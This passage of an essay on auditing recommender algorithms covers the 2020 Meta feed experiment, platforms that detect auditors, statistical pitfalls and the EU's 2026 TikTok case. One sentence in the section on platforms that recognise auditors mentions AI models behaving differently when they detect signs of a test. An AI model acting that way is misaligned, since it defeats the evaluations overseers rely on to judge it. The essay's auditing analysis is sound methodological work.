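A system may change while an auditor is studying it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9 percent lower share of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, which suggested that the algorithm was limiting misinformation.

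Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group's feed had changed partway through the experiment. Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking during that time to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, and the study did not report them.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One method reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hateful or incited violence, so a post that the software judged 60 percent likely to break the rules lost 60 percent of its distribution. Meta withdrew some of the measures on November 30 or in early December, before the experiment ended, so the study's average covers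 at least three versions of the feed.

Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 22 percent without them (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). If they were in force only for the 51 days from the election onward, the gap would have been about 32 percent. These figures are rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election misinformation could have hidden a larger effect of the changes. Still, on these figures, the dispute seems to be more about the size of the algorithm's effect than its direction.

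According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their results and pointed out that they had urged caution in interpreting them. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The researchers had far better access than most outside auditors. According to UT Austin's Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could not censor their findings, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. The researchers had also registered their plans in advance. But as Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and a company that knew it was being studied could change its system to look better. Bagchi and colleagues don't show that Meta changed its system for that reason, and the election gave it another reason to make changes.

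An auditor can reduce this risk by analyzing each week separately and by running a few accounts whose behavior never changes. If those accounts' feeds suddenly shift, she knows that the system or the supply of posts has changed. She should also date her claims, because a correct result can become outdated. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* notes that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, after the experiments but before their publication.

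### Platforms that recognize the auditor

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have shown the same low emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and American regulators made the cheating public in 2015.

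A platform could treat auditors the same way. Suppose dieting videos make up 10 percent of what real users see, but the platform recognizes 80 percent of an auditor's accounts and shows them none. The auditor will measure 2 percent, and adding accounts will make her more certain of the wrong figure. TikTok banned test accounts in earlier audits, which shows that it can detect some of them, but not that it gives the others a special feed. AI models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test create a similar problem, even if the company didn't plan it.

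A platform can also mislead people about its reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, compare such a platform to a bouncer who turns a man away because of his origins but blames his shoes. They proved that a service can always invent an acceptable rule that would have produced the same decision for that person, so no one can detect the lie from their own case alone. Two people can sometimes expose it by comparing their cases, for example if the bouncer admitted someone else in the same shoes. This is another reason for Uber drivers to pool their records.

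Choosing test cases carefully does not always let an auditor defend a stronger claim. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, Godinot and colleagues (2024) considered a platform that can alter its model as long as the model still gives the answers the auditor has recorded. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, those answers place no limits on how it treats anyone else. They proved that, in this case, no strategy for choosing test cases beats picking them at random, for instance when estimating how differently a system treats two groups.

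An auditor's best protection is a second source of data that the platform can't easily adjust to match the first. *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (Bourrée et al., 2023) proposes checking the answers from an official research interface against data scraped from the site. A mismatch could reveal manipulation, but deleted posts and outdated counts also cause mismatches. Records donated by real users provide a similar check on data from test accounts.

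Keeping test methods secret also helps. European Commission officials said they do this when testing TikTok so that platforms can't game the tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. But other researchers then can't repeat the tests or check them for mistakes.

### Many outcomes, few reported

An auditor who makes 60 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about three false positives, even if the platform treats all her accounts alike. If she published only those three, they would look like evidence that the platform treats the accounts differently.

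The auditor can name her main outcomes in advance, publish all 60 results, and retest any surprising ones on new accounts. She could also demand stronger evidence from each comparison, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays at 5 percent. But she would need more than twice as many accounts to have the same chance of detecting a real difference.

Researchers also need to publish null results. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes an experiment that cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70 percent but had no measurable effect on many preregistered outcomes. If researchers publish only positive findings, the literature will be misleading even when each study is sound. If 40 teams audited a feed that treats everyone alike, each using a 5 percent significance threshold, about two would find a difference by chance, and those two would have the most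 reason to publish.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm them when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

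The Commission's case against TikTok rests on two duties under the Digital Services Act, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. Article 34 requires large platforms to assess how the design of their recommender systems contributes to risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok did not assess the risks properly and that its safeguards do too little, but it does not have to show what the feed maximizes. A feed that maximized viewing time, likes or return visits could draw people into "rabbit holes", and TikTok would have the same duties in each case.

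An official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, so they had much more than black-box access.

TikTok's own risk report partly supports the Commission. Isola explains that TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is supposed to prevent runs of similar videos on subjects that are allowed but could harm people through repetition. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok justifies its rating of the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that broke its rules, but those removals don't show how often it repeats videos that follow the rules.

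TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review, according to which TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group without them. Comparing that group with everyone else could show directly how well the changes worked.

The Commission worded some of its claims more carefully than others. *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes its finding that the algorithm's design "may play an important role" in creating rabbit holes. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that TikTok serves more of the same "every time a user scrolls or likes a video". Her claim is much harder to defend, because people also scroll to get away from a video.

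The Commission also said that the "not interested" button may not be enough because the algorithm "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The experiments with cloned TikTok accounts only partly support the claim about the button, which usually worked better than skipping but did not always have a lasting effect. The claim about viewing time concerns how much weight the algorithm gives one signal relative to another, and the internal documents may support it better than test accounts could.

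TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides. It had not yet formally replied when Dittmer (2026) published *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* on November 16, and no later step appears to have followed by early December. The procedure has no fixed deadline. The Commission could eventually fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover but says it would rather fix the problem, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*.

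### Does a remedy require knowing the objective?

Isola argues that a safeguard's effectiveness depends on whether it reduces how often, and for how long, people receive harmful sequences of videos. On this view, a regulator can measure the repetition and leave TikTok to work out how to reduce it. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies, which have the data, would have to prove they meet.

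The argument for finding out the objective is that a company can comply with a remedy and still pursue the goal that caused the harm. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok could remove viewing time from its formula but still judge each change to the feed by time spent. Any substitute that kept people watching, such as a higher weight on comments, would then do well in its tests, and the feed could gradually return to its old behavior.

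The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, has a similar weakness. According to Martin, it would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Taken literally, that would allow a platform to base 99 percent of a video's score on engagement and 1 percent on a survey. An inspector would need the ranking weights, or a good experiment, to find out whether the survey made any difference.

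A limit on repetition would catch the feed if it went back to showing 30 sad videos in a row, whatever the cause, but might not catch it if it showed 30 about gambling instead. Regulators can therefore use the system's effects alone to establish a breach and to check whether a particular harm has shrunk. To anticipate which harm might replace it, they need to know what the company rewards when it chooses between versions of the feed.

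The Commission has also called on TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. It could ask TikTok to record, after a user rejects a subject, how many of the next 100 videos are about that subject, and to explain why it kept or dropped each change to the algorithm that affected that number.
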